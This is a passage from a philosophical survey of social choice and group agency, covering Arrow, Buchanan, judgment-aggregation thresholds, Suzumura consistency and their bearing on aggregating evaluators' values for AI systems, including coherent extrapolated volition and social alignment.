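Arrow's theorem requires a group's ranking to be as orderly as a rational person's. Arrow defended this requirement in 1951, saying that a social ranking should "reflect rational choice-making". In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan accused Arrow of transferring properties of individual choice to collective choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) recounts.

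We call a person irrational when her choices defeat her aims. On Buchanan's view, a society has no aims beyond those of its members, so nobody has made a mistake when the 23 voters produce a majority cycle. The 12 who put A above B, the 13 who put B above C and the 15 who put C above A are different sets of people, and each set has said what it wants. Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter from Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent*, begins by asking which decision-making unit "rationality" describes.

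Buchanan and Richard Wagner applied the point to politicians in *Democracy in Deficit* (1977), in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) reprints. A politician needs the support of a majority, and different people make up the majority on different issues. Her record therefore need not look like the choices of one rational person. If she votes for lower taxes to please one coalition and for higher spending to please another, she may be pursuing re-election rationally.

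Buchanan also thought that unstable majorities do some good. Econlib (2013) quotes his remark that a stable result under majority rule would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority's will on the outvoted minority". Suppose the 23 voters can reopen their question every year. If they start with A, the 15 who prefer C can replace it. The 13 who prefer B to C can then replace C, and the 12 who prefer A to B can bring back A. Every voter wins at least one of these three votes, because a voter who lost all three would have to prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, and no voter has circular preferences.

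Shifting majorities do not protect a permanent minority. If 12 of the 23 agreed about everything, their first choice would win every year and the other 11 would always lose. Shifting majorities also do not protect anyone from irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir.

Cycling can also leave everyone worse off. Econlib notes that voting can produce an outcome that everyone dislikes. For example, suppose three voters rank four options in the orders ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. B beats C, A beats B and D beats A, each by two votes to one. If the group starts with C and holds those votes in turn, it ends up with D, although all three voters prefer C to D. The group would unanimously return to C if someone called a fourth vote between C and D.

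### Arrow's answer

In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow gave a different defence of transitivity, arguing that it matters because it makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. He didn't develop the idea, but the economist Plott (1973) worked out what it involves in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Suppose a group divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. Its procedure is path independent if the result doesn't depend on how the group divided the options.

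Majority voting among the 23 voters fails this test:

| First round | Winners | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, and B against C | A and B | A |
| A against C, and B against C | C and B | B |
| A against B, and A against C | A and C | C |

Each option wins under one of the divisions, and nothing about the voters favours one division over another. Whoever arranges the first round can therefore pick the winner.

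This is a real objection to cycles, but it doesn't justify everything that Arrow's theorem assumes. Plott showed that a group can have path independence without full transitivity, since its strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. Amartya Sen had already shown that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, though he admitted that few people would find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule of this kind gives power to what he called a liberum veto oligarchy, a set of people who get their way whenever they all agree, and any one of whom can stop the group from strictly preferring an option that he or she likes less. The set may contain one person, who is then a dictator, or it may contain everyone. If all 23 voters belong to it, the group has to rank A, B and C as equally good, because no option has unanimous support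 against another. That result doesn't depend on the path, but it doesn't help the group decide.

A group can escape the oligarchy by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. A Borda count of the same ballots gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. If the group uses these same scores at every stage, C wins no matter how the group divides the options. So Arrow's second defence does give people a reason to want a single ranking when they must choose one option from a fixed list.

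This reason, however, differs in kind from his first, because it rests on what the members want from a voting procedure and not on what rationality requires of a society. Arrow had in effect abandoned the position that Buchanan attacked. Buchanan could add that much of politics involves no final choice, since a legislature can return to the question next year and today's losers may prefer that it does.

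When a group judges connected questions, path independence even counts against enforcing consistency. If the three evaluators take separate majority votes on "safe", "helpful" and "give it", they get the same three answers in any order. The order matters only when they forbid contradictions and let earlier answers determine later ones. A defender of inconsistent groups can therefore claim that enforcing consistency, rather than the contradiction, makes the outcome depend on the order of the votes.

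### Sugden's challenge to the theory of agency

Robert Sugden criticized the theory of agency itself in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a critical notice of *Group Agency*. He complains that List and Pettit demand consistency of groups without showing where the demand comes from. Considering the possible sources strengthens his complaint. As a matter of logic, "safe", "helpful" and "withhold it" cannot all be right under the evaluators' shared rule, but it doesn't follow that the evaluators must do anything about it. If the demand comes from usefulness, it holds only where contradictions do damage, and that damage has to be shown. If it comes from the definition of an agent, a group may ask why it should want to be an agent in that sense.

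Sugden also observes that people are agents even though they violate decision theory, the formal account of rational choice. In experiments, many people choose the safer of two bets and then put a higher price on the riskier one. We still take them to have beliefs and goals. It would be odd to hold groups to a stricter standard than people, since our idea of an agent came from people.

Finally, he argues that an agent can be predictable without having consistent beliefs and desires. List and Pettit ascribe beliefs and goals to a group because doing so explains its behaviour. But a town council might decide every proposal by majority vote and never check its decisions against one another. Anyone who knew the councillors' opinions could forecast all its decisions, including those that conflict. A forecaster who assumed the council would avoid contradictions would do worse.

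List and Pettit's best reply to the point about fallible people is that a tendency towards logical consistency is much less than decision theory demands. In *Group Agency* they say that we regard a group as an agent only if we think something is wrong when its attitudes are inconsistent. Someone who prices two bets inconsistently will often want to correct herself once she sees the conflict, whereas the council has made it a policy not to look for conflicts. The reply depends on this difference between a lapse and a policy, and it is a good one, although some people stand by both choices even after hearing the problem explained.

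The point about prediction can also be answered. Many predictable things are not agents, and forecasting the council's decisions from its members' opinions treats it much like the pedestrians on a street. A builder who signs a contract with the council wants to hold it to its word, and being able to predict that it will break its word does not meet that need.

These replies leave Sugden's first complaint mostly unanswered. They explain why a group that makes promises and gives reasons should be consistent about the matters they concern. They don't show that a group that doesn't aim to do either has failed at anything or cannot act.

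In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality*, Gaus (2012) calls List and Pettit's approach constructivist because they treat the discursive dilemma as a primary threat to group reasoning and prefer, with qualifications, to repair it by having groups vote on premises. He contrasts this with an ecological approach, inspired by Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a rule's merit depends on how well it works in the environment where people use it. Buyers and sellers in a market can arrive at useful prices without collectively holding a consistent set of beliefs. List and Pettit can agree about markets, since they deny that a market or an electorate holds attitudes at all. The harder cases are institutions with a fixed membership that take votes and publish reasons.

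### Legislatures and courts

Legislatures routinely contradict themselves. For decades the United States Congress propped up the price of tobacco while paying for campaigns against smoking. In *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle (1992) argued that judges will not find a single legislative intention behind a statute, because shifting majorities and the order of votes shape it. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook (1982) drew a similar lesson for the Supreme Court in *Ways of Criticizing the Court*. He argued that, given Arrow's theorem, critics ask for the impossible when they expect justices who decide by majority vote to produce a perfectly consistent body of law.

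A famous example is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949). The Constitution lets federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states. Congress had extended that power to suits involving residents of Washington, D.C., which is not a state, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the extension was constitutional.

| Justices | Does the District count as a state here? | Can Congress rely on its other powers? | Uphold the law? |
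|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and two others | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge and one other | yes | no | yes |
| Four dissenters | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (7 to 2) | no (6 to 3) | yes (5 to 4) |

The Court rejected both grounds for the law but still upheld it, and the District's residents can still sue in federal court. Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that a court in this position takes no further vote on which majority view to revise. It announces the result and moves on to the next case.

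*Tidewater* shows that a group can make an effective decision without consistent collective reasons for it. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* confirms that this is normal. Whenever scholars have found the Supreme Court in a discursive dilemma, lawyers have agreed about who won but disagreed about what the decision means for later cases. After *Tidewater*, some courts followed the votes on the separate issues and others followed the outcome, and legal scholars generally report that dilemma decisions make confusing precedents. The contradictions may not be the only cause, because the law on a question that divides the justices so badly may be hard to apply to new facts anyway.

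Legislatures such as Congress can also function with inconsistent records, partly because judges and officials usually reconcile conflicting statutes before anybody has to obey both. This reliance on other institutions weakens the comparison between a legislature and a group agent.

### How later judges treat a court's contradictions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* also tests whether judges treat the Supreme Court as a single rational agent. It uses cases in which a majority supported a holding but split between two premises, neither of which had majority support. In *Tidewater*, for example, a majority held that Congress could open the federal courts to residents of the District of Columbia. The paper argues that if later judges see the Court as a rational agent, they should treat the premises as being as authoritative as the holding, because a rational agent has reasons for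 its views. If they see only the votes of its members, they should give the holding more weight than the premises.

Few cases have the right structure. An earlier catalogue listed 146 dilemmas from 1946 to 2010, and five of them qualified. A search with OpenAI's o3 model produced 24 candidates, of which 15 passed a manual check, including four of those five. Adding the fifth made 16 cases, but two were too recent for the citation database. In each of the remaining 14, one premise came from the plurality opinion, written for the justices who announced the judgment, and the other from a concurrence, written for those who agreed with the result. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified each later judicial reference as positive, negative or neutral. The paper then excluded the neutral references and compared the scores of the holding and the premises within each case.

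| Comparison | Holding scored higher | Premise scored higher | Tied | Median gap | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding and plurality's premise | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 | about 0.04 |
| Holding and concurrence's premise | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 | about 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the holding if there were no real difference. Both comparisons point the way the paper predicted, but the gaps are small. If a positive reference counts as 1 and a negative one as −1, a gap of 0.034 amounts to fewer than two extra positive references per hundred. The holding outscored both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases. A joint test of whether it tends to outscore both gives a p-value of 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold, or 0.212 if ties count against the holding.

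The paper concludes that judges view the Court in terms of its members' votes and that the discursive dilemma gives no reason to believe in group minds. Even if the numbers were stronger, List and Pettit could reply that a group using a conclusion-based procedure accepts the holding but takes no collective view of the premises, so we would expect others to give the premises less weight. Such a group has gaps in its views but no contradictions. The result therefore counts more against another of their claims, that a group must generally avoid such gaps to perform robustly as an agent.

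### The argument that group agency is not rational

Flanagan thinks List and Pettit drew the wrong conclusion from the impossibility theorems. He frames the dispute as a choice between two claims about groups and argues for the one they reject.

1. No acceptable rule for combining members' attitudes guarantees that a group's intentions will be rational, meaning that they fit its beliefs about what justifies them.
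2. People nevertheless ascribe intentions to groups, and they are often right to. The Supreme Court did decide to uphold the law in *Tidewater*.
3. So either some group intentions do not follow from members' attitudes by a rule, or some are not rational.
4. Nobody can identify a group's intention except by applying a rule to its members' attitudes.
5. So some group intentions are not rational.

List and Pettit accept the third step but hold that group intentions are rational, so they conclude that some group intentions do not follow from members' attitudes by a rule. Their disagreement with Flanagan is therefore about the fourth step, which he defends by contrasting a group with a prime minister. We can learn what a prime minister intends from her spokesman, without knowing anything about her neurons, because she knows her own mind and can tell him. A group cannot tell its spokesman anything,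 so he has to find out how the members voted and know which pattern of votes counts as a decision.

Pettit offered one reply in 2014, arguing that a spokesperson has the authority to dictate what the group intends. On this view, she cannot misreport the group's intentions, because her declaration commits the group. But then "the group intends whatever its spokesperson declares" looks like another rule, which the members must have accepted for her declarations to count.

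The first step is easier to challenge. Some rules do guarantee consistency, including the premise-based procedure and a rule that lets the chair decide whenever the votes conflict. Flanagan answers that these rules make a group consistent mechanically, without reflection, and so fall short of rationality. He accepts that a straw vote, in which members learn of a conflict and choose what to revise, would involve reflection, but objects that groups seldom use it and that, with three or more ways to restore consistency, the vote among them can itself run in a cycle. The first objection only describes what existing groups do, so it is no reason to avoid adopting a straw vote where contradictions cause trouble.

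His conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "non-rational group agency" suggests. He accepts a mismatch between a group's decision and its reasons, but he still requires transitivity as a minimum, which rules out circular intentions. People hesitate to say that a group with a majority cycle intends anything, whereas nobody hesitated over *Tidewater*. Flanagan's explanation is that a count of votes on the options exposes a cycle at once but doesn't show whether the decision fits the majority's views about the reasons.

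### An AI that settles each question separately

An AI built on this view would apply the same fair procedure to each question and accept contradictions between the answers. For yes-or-no questions, the natural procedure is majority rule, with one vote for each person. In the safe-and-helpful case, the AI would record all three majority verdicts and withhold the output, because most evaluators voted to withhold it.

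If a user asked why, the AI should report those votes, as a trustee would, and add that only one evaluator thought the output both safe and helpful. It should not invent reasoning that the group never followed. No evaluator's view has been overruled to make the group's judgments consistent.

Under this design, the AI must not combine the recorded answers to reach new conclusions about what to do. If it reasoned from "safe" and "helpful" to "give it", it would switch to the premise-based procedure and override the vote to withhold. A developer who asked the evaluators only about safety and helpfulness would make the same switch without noticing. On this view, people have to vote directly on each action, and their votes about reasons only provide information.

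The AI still cannot take incompatible actions. If a group votes in May to withhold an output and in June to release it, the AI has to treat the later vote as replacing the earlier one, as a legislature does when it repeals a law. The AI also has to choose when there is a majority cycle among three responses. Following Buchanan, it might adopt one of them provisionally and let a later majority replace it.

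New cases are harder because an assistant gets requests every minute that nobody has voted on, and it must extend past decisions to cover them. If it looks to the collective record for a principle, it will face the same problem as the judges who had to apply *Tidewater*. One part of the record supports releasing whatever is safe and helpful, but another part shows that the AI withheld an output labeled both safe and helpful.

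The AI can avoid this by generalising from the individual evaluators. Each evaluator is consistent, so a model of how evaluator 1 judges safety and helpfulness can predict her vote on whether to release an output she has never seen. The AI can do this for each evaluator and count the predicted votes. It then needs no collective principle, but inaccurate predictions would make its decisions less fair, and the evaluators would need a way to correct any vote it wrongly cast for them.

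## Acting only where people agree

An AI that settles each question separately has a view on everything its constituency votes on, and some of those views may conflict. Another design keeps the collective values consistent by having the AI act only on what its constituency agrees about and take no collective position on the rest. List and Pettit included this among the ways to avoid their theorem's conclusion, although they doubted that a group with no position on many questions could perform robustly as an agent.

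### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It suggests that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should have the goal of acting on what humanity would want under better conditions.

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. To extrapolate Fred's volition is to predict what he would choose if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had developed further in the company of other people. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred he hopes to outgrow, the AI leaves that wish out.

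Yudkowsky named three ways such predictions can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it is to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

The AI would model everyone in this way and then look for coherence. By this Yudkowsky meant strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. This kind of coherence is a relation between people, so it differs from every rung on the ladder of coherence. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%.

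Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thought this would probably justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but might not justify encouraging anyone to eat more cheesecake.

In a remark on the online forum LessWrong, he explained that the AI should act only where people's wishes agree, and that "coherent" in the name is not a prediction that they will. Elsewhere, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the decision to people. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in an orderly way instead of guessing.

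Agreement in this sense does not require unanimity, so it can go against a minority. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of people might, even after extrapolation, vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to rule this out with a list of rights, because the programmers would be imposing their own list on humanity. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would inspect the predicted outcome and either approve or stop it.

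### The ordering on which society agrees

A more recent proposal relies on agreement that people have already reached. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everybody else it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that is directly aligned because it keeps people on a social network, as its operator wants, but socially misaligned because it makes them more politically polarised. The operator notices the polarisation and carries on.

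Ideally, society would have a complete ranking of the options for the AI to follow, but Korinek and Balwit do not expect one to exist, because of the results of Condorcet and Arrow. They settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. If people agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about B and C, the ordering places A above both and leaves B and C unranked against each other. An AI is socially aligned if its choices never contradict the ordering. In this example, it must not pick B or C when A is available, but it may pick either when A is unavailable.

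This condition is weaker than Yudkowsky's. An AI that always chose B over C would satisfy it, even if choosing B made C permanently impossible. Yudkowsky's AI would try to keep both options available until people had made up their minds.

Korinek and Balwit divide the gaps into two kinds. On some matters, people disagree about the best choice but agree that someone should be free to make it, as when a company designs a new product. On others, any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit look to political institutions to resolve the conflict. They see rights as a common way to write down a partial ordering. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, protects certain freedoms and leaves much else undecided.

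They also suggest that near-universal agreement could replace unanimity, so that a few dissenters do not stop society from preferring to save lives. But contradictions can return once the standard drops below unanimity. Unanimous judgments are consistent because each member holds all of them and is consistent.

### How much agreement guarantees consistency

The example of the employee-owned company considering a safety guard shows how high the standard for agreement may have to be. Three workers each doubted a different one of the three premises, so all three opposed buying the guard. If a fourth worker accepts every premise and wants to buy it, each premise has the support of three out of four workers, and so does the decision not to buy. These four judgments cannot all be right, even though each has a 75% majority.

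List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, uses an example with this structure and works out what threshold would prevent the inconsistency. A set of propositions is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. The four judgments above form such a set. Let k be the size of the largest such set among the propositions under consideration and their denials. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members do, the propositions it accepts are always consistent.

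In List and Pettit's version of this result, k was the number of questions. Counting dissenters in the same way proves the new version. If the group accepted an inconsistent set of propositions, that set would contain a minimally inconsistent set with at most k members. Fewer than 1/k of the people fail to accept any given one of these, so at least one person would accept them all, which no consistent person can do.

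In the safe-and-helpful case, the largest minimally inconsistent sets have three members, such as "safe", "helpful" and "withhold it", so k is 3. The evaluators' two-thirds majorities fall just short of the threshold, as they did under List and Pettit's version.

A threshold of exactly two thirds would still have allowed an inconsistent result. Evaluator 1 rejects "helpful", evaluator 2 rejects "safe" and evaluator 3 rejects "withhold it", so each proposition has the support of two thirds of the evaluators, but nobody accepts all three. The same can happen with a minimally inconsistent set of any size k. If the people are divided into k equal groups and each group rejects a different member of the set, every member has the support of exactly (k − 1)/k of the people.

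The new k depends on how the questions are connected, so it can be much smaller than the number of questions. With a thousand unrelated yes-or-no questions, a proposition can contradict only its own denial, so k is 2 and a simple majority is enough. The threshold rises as longer chains of propositions are logically connected.

| Largest minimally inconsistent set (k) | Support needed among 1,000 people |
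|---|---|
| 2 | 501 |
| 3 | 667 |
| 4 | 751 |
| 10 | 901 |
| 100 | 991 |

*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that a result from the 1970s about rankings is a special case. With k options, the longest possible cycle has k links, so requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k on each pair rules out cycles. For the 23 voters and their three options, that means 16 votes, one more than their largest majority, the 15 who prefer C to A.

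The threshold guarantees consistency, but the group may still reject what follows from its own views. Suppose 100 evaluators judge an output. Forty think it is both safe and helpful, 30 think it is only safe and 30 think it is only helpful. "Safe" and "helpful" each get 70 votes and pass. Together they imply that the AI should give the output, but only 40 evaluators think it should. The 60 who would withhold it are too few to pass the threshold either. If the AI draws the conclusion, its views stay consistent, but it acts against a majority even though it is meant to act only where people agree. If it doesn't, it accepts two premises and ignores what they imply. Dietrich and List prove that, when one threshold applies to every proposition and k is more than 2, only requiring unanimity always avoids this choice.

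The threshold also limits the power of whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the group in the same example takes its questions in order and accepts whatever follows from its earlier answers. If it votes on safety and helpfulness first, it then accepts "give it". If it starts with "give it", it reaches no view on that question. No order leads it to accept "withhold it". By Dietrich and List's theorem, a threshold above (k − 1)/k ensures that changing the order never turns a yes into a no, though the order may still determine whether a question gets an answer.

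### Preferences with gaps

An AI that ranks options only where people agree can leave gaps in its ranking, so it needs a standard of coherence that allows for them. Transitivity is awkward here because it can force the AI to fill a gap by ranking A against C based on how each compares with B, even if the group's members are evenly split between A and C.

In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition weaker than transitivity. Suppose A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and so on along a chain of any length. Suzumura consistency requires only that the last option is not strictly better than the first. The group may rank the two as equally good or not rank them at all. The condition is stronger than a ban on only cycles of strict preferences, and for a complete ranking it is equivalent to transitivity.

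| Preferences | Free of strict cycles? | Suzumura consistent? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B, B better than C, C better than A | no | no | no |
| A better than B, B and C equally good, C and A equally good | yes | no | no |
| A better than B, B better than C, no view on A and C | yes | yes | no |
| A better than B, no view on how C compares with either | yes | yes | yes |

The second and fourth rows describe the two voters from the ladder of coherence, one of whom ranks the options A, B, C and the other C, A, B. The rows differ only in whether the group treats a disagreement as a tie (second row) or a gap (fourth row), and this determines whether someone can exploit the group. An AI with the preferences in the second row would swap A for C and then C for B, since it regards each swap as fair, and would then pay a small fee to exchange B for A, which it strictly prefers.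 This is a money pump, because the AI ends up with A again but has lost the fee.

*A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) notes that Suzumura consistency is exactly the condition that blocks the classic pump. In the pump, a series of swaps brings the agent back to its starting point. Every swap must lead to something at least as good, and at least one must be a strict improvement, or the agent would not pay. A trader can therefore pump the agent exactly when its ranking has a cycle that contains a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. This equivalence assumes that the AI refuses to swap options it cannot compare. If it accepted those swaps as readily as it accepts ties, a trader could also pump the AI in the fourth row.

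Bossert and Suzumura then worked out which aggregation rules become possible when Suzumura consistency replaces transitivity and the group may leave pairs unranked. They required a rule to work for every combination of individual rankings and to treat all people alike and all options alike. The rule also had to follow any preference that somebody holds and nobody opposes, and rank two options equally if everyone is indifferent between them.

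John Weymark showed that if the group's ranking must be transitive, only the Pareto rule meets conditions like these. The Pareto rule ranks one option at least as high as another only when everyone does, so a single objector can leave the two unranked. If the ranking only has to be Suzumura consistent, a rule can rank options despite some objections. With m options, it may rank one above another if supporters outnumber opponents by more than m − 1 to one, which is more than two to one for three options. If every person takes a side, this means requiring a majority of more than (m − 1)/m, the same formula as for judgments.

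In one of Bossert and Suzumura's examples, four people rank three options in the orders ABC, ABC, CAB and BCA. A beats B by three votes to one, and B beats C by the same margin. Both margins are above two to one, so the group can rank A above B and B above C. A and C tie at two votes each, so the group leaves them unranked. A transitive ranking with the first two preferences would also have to place A above C.

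These extra rules are available only if there are more people than options. With m options, an option that one person opposes needs at least m supporters, so a group of m or fewer people can never overrule an objector. An election with millions of voters and a handful of candidates, the case Bossert and Suzumura emphasise, easily meets this condition. The limit matters more for an AI that writes text, because there are far more possible paragraphs than people on Earth. To escape the Pareto rule, the developer has to cut the possible responses down to a shortlist. With five responses on the list, a response needs more than four supporters for each opponent. Whoever draws up the shortlist can therefore influence both which response is chosen and how much agreement it needs.

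Giving up equal treatment of the members doesn't remove the difficulty. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) assumes that there are at least as many options as people and that the rule treats options alike, never lowers an option because it gains support, and at least sometimes ranks one option above another. It proves that at least one member can then always stop the group from ranking an option as high as one that member prefers. The paper still regards Suzumura consistency as more natural than transitivity when the group may leave some options uncompared, since it rules out contradictory recommendations without forcing comparisons that nobody has made.

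### When people agree on little

People may agree on too little for this approach to be of much use. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to shrink as the group grows. The staff, shareholders and suppliers of one company may all want its AI to win customers from a rival, while society as a whole agrees on little more than that the two should compete lawfully. A general-purpose AI faces this problem for two reasons. It serves many people, and it handles many connected questions, which raises the share of people who must agree towards unanimity.

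People also agree more readily on general aims than on how to weigh them against each other. Almost everyone wants a medical AI to help save lives and respect patients' wishes, but they can still disagree about what it should recommend when an adult refuses a lifesaving blood transfusion.

Yudkowsky answered that extrapolation would reveal more agreement than we see now, because some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or hasty thinking. He guessed that people's wishes would be most likely to converge where the need was most obvious. He also conceded that if their wishes remained too unpredictable, there would be no such thing as what humanity wanted and his proposal would fail. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge among the proposal's main problems. People also cannot check extrapolated agreement the way they can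 check present agreement, because it is a prediction about what they would think after years of reflection.

Other replies accept people's present opinions and don't require the threshold to rule out every contradiction. List suggests tolerating contradictions that are hard to find. He measures how blatant an inconsistency is by the smallest number of beliefs that produce it. Believing both P and its denial is therefore far more blatant than holding a thousand beliefs that conflict only when all are taken together. If an AI accepts whatever more than 90% of people accept, any contradiction in its views must involve at least 11 propositions. That may be good enough for an AI whose decisions each depend on only a few judgments.

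The threshold can also differ between propositions. Dietrich and List prove that the group's views are consistent as long as, within each minimally inconsistent set, the required shares add up to more than the number of propositions in the set minus one. For the three propositions in the safe-and-helpful case, they must add up to more than two, or 200%. A developer could require 90% support for "safe" and more than 55% for every other proposition. If all three passed, at most 10% of people would dissent on "safe" and fewer than 45% on each of the other two, so the dissenters would still add up to less than everyone.

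Under this rule, support from two of the three evaluators is enough for the AI to accept "helpful" and "withhold it", but not "safe", so it withholds a helpful output whose safety remains in doubt. The result is consistent and sensibly cautious about declaring things safe. But the developer chose which judgment needed more support. If "withhold it" had needed 90% and "safe" only 55%, the AI would have accepted both premises and reached no direct verdict on release.

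A fixed threshold can also reject the views of people who agree about everything. If 60 of 100 evaluators share the same complete set of answers, the group could adopt that set without any risk of contradiction, yet a two-thirds rule might accept none of it. In *Local Supermajorities*, Cariani (2015) studies rules that set the threshold partly according to the opinions people hold. He characterises these rules by the condition that if a majority accepts a set of judgments, the group should accept it too. This helps when a majority shares an outlook, but not in the case of the three evaluators, since no two of them give the same set of answers.

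### When the AI has to act anyway

A group can decline to form a view on whether to release an output, but the AI must still either release it or withhold it. The AI will withhold the output if the developer has told it to withhold unless people agree on release, and will release it if told to release unless people agree on withholding. The evaluators' opinions are the same in both cases, so the developer's default determines the outcome.

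A gap in the ranking does not always prevent the AI from choosing. Sen (2018), in *The importance of incompleteness*, observes that Suzumura consistency leads towards maximality rather than optimality. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Maximality is easier to achieve because an option can be maximal without being comparable to all the others. In Bossert and Suzumura's example, the four people have no collective view on A and C, so A is not optimal. But B is worse than A and C is worse than B, so A is the only maximal option and the AI can choose it even though A and C remain unranked.

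Where several options are maximal, the default matters again, and it often favours those who already do well. Suppose an AI runs a town's reservoir and opens the sluices every morning on an old schedule that gives most of the water to a few large farms. The town is considering four schedules, so a change needs the support of more than 75% of the residents. If 70% want to share the water equally and 30% want to keep the old schedule, the AI keeps it. If the town had started with equal shares, the same 30% could not have introduced the old schedule. They also have little reason to compromise, because the old schedule stays in place if they refuse.

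Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in his own proposal. If changes needed broad agreement, people might never get far from the programmers' first design, and a rule requiring compromise is hard to repeal because repealing it also requires compromise. Two days after writing his rules for how much agreement the AI needs, he stopped treating them as a fixed part of the initial design and suggested that a sufficiently strong majority should be able to rewrite the system.

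He could still reply that keeping options open is different from leaving things as they are. An AI that wants to preserve the town's choices might repair the dam, store more water or refuse to sign a thirty-year contract with the farms, and all of these require action. This approach works well for decisions that can wait, but it doesn't help residents who need the water this summer, because each day on the old schedule uses up water they cannot get back.

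Korinek and Balwit reply that the dispute should go to political institutions. Residents who disagree about the water may agree that the town council should allocate it by majority vote. The AI can then follow the council and still act on something its constituency agrees about, which is who should decide. However, a council that votes on many connected questions can contradict itself, so the problem of consistency moves to the council. The reply also fails when people dispute the council's authority, or when the AI serves people in many countries with no common institution.

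A third option is to stop favoring the existing arrangement. The AI can use the supermajority rule only to eliminate options that people agree are worse, then choose among the rest by simple majority or lottery, without having to claim that its constituency prefers the result. If it switches too freely between unranked options, it can be money-pumped again, so it has to keep to a choice for some time. The town could draw lots among the remaining schedules at the start of each season. The farms would then have no advantage from having had the water first, but everyone would find it harder to decide what to plant.

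## Deciding from reasons rather than from votes

Majority votes, supermajority thresholds and straw votes all derive a group's view from its members' opinions. In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden (2019) argues that what a group ought to believe depends on its evidence, and that its members' opinions are the wrong place to start because counting them doesn't settle what the evidence supports. If he is right, the discursive dilemma comes from a way of forming collective beliefs that groups have no reason to accept.

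### Consistency as a by-product

The idea comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who developed it for individuals in 2007. He distinguished requirements of reason, which concern how well a person's attitudes fit the reasons for them, from requirements of coherence, which concern how well those attitudes fit one another. Suppose someone believes exactly what her evidence supports, and her evidence never supports both a statement and its denial. She will never believe both, even if she never checks for contradictions.

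Hedden extends this to groups:

1. A group ought to believe a proposition if and only if its evidence supports it.
2. Only truths can be evidence. He calls this Factivity.
3. A body of evidence supports only one attitude to each proposition. He calls this Uniqueness.
4. So a group that believes what its evidence supports will be consistent.

The argument fails without Factivity, because a group could then have both "the output passed its safety test" and "the output failed its safety test" in its evidence, with equal support for believing each. It also fails without Uniqueness. If two ways of weighing the same test results were reasonable, a group could use one to conclude that the output is safe and the other to conclude that it is unsafe. A rule against switching between them would be a requirement of coherence, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Hedden acknowledges that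 many philosophers reject Uniqueness, and he doesn't defend it in the article. He adds that even if only one way of weighing evidence is correct, it may be indeterminate which.

He also leaves open what a group's evidence consists of. It might include everything that any member knows, or only what all of them know, or it might depend on how the group is organised. One of his examples shows why the choice matters. Somebody draws an object from an urn that holds equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One person learns that the object is black and another learns that it is a cube, so each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a black cube. If the group's evidence includes everything that either of them knows, the group should be certain that it is a black cube, contrary to the opinion they share.

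### Whether a vote is evidence

Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit had reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasons and Rationality: The Case of Group Agents* (2015), that consistency is a separate requirement from responding to reasons. A group has no senses of its own, so it learns about the world through its members. Buchak and Pettit therefore compared the members' votes to a person's perceptions, and held that a majority vote for a proposition gives the group conclusive reason to believe it. On this account, the three evaluators collectively have conclusive reason to believe that the output is safe, that it is helpful and that the AI should withhold it. The group would contradict itself if it responded perfectly to these reasons.

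Hedden replies that a majority can believe something false, so majority opinion is not evidence in the required sense. Since the evaluators' three verdicts can't all be true, at most two can belong to the group's evidence, and any two imply that the third is false.

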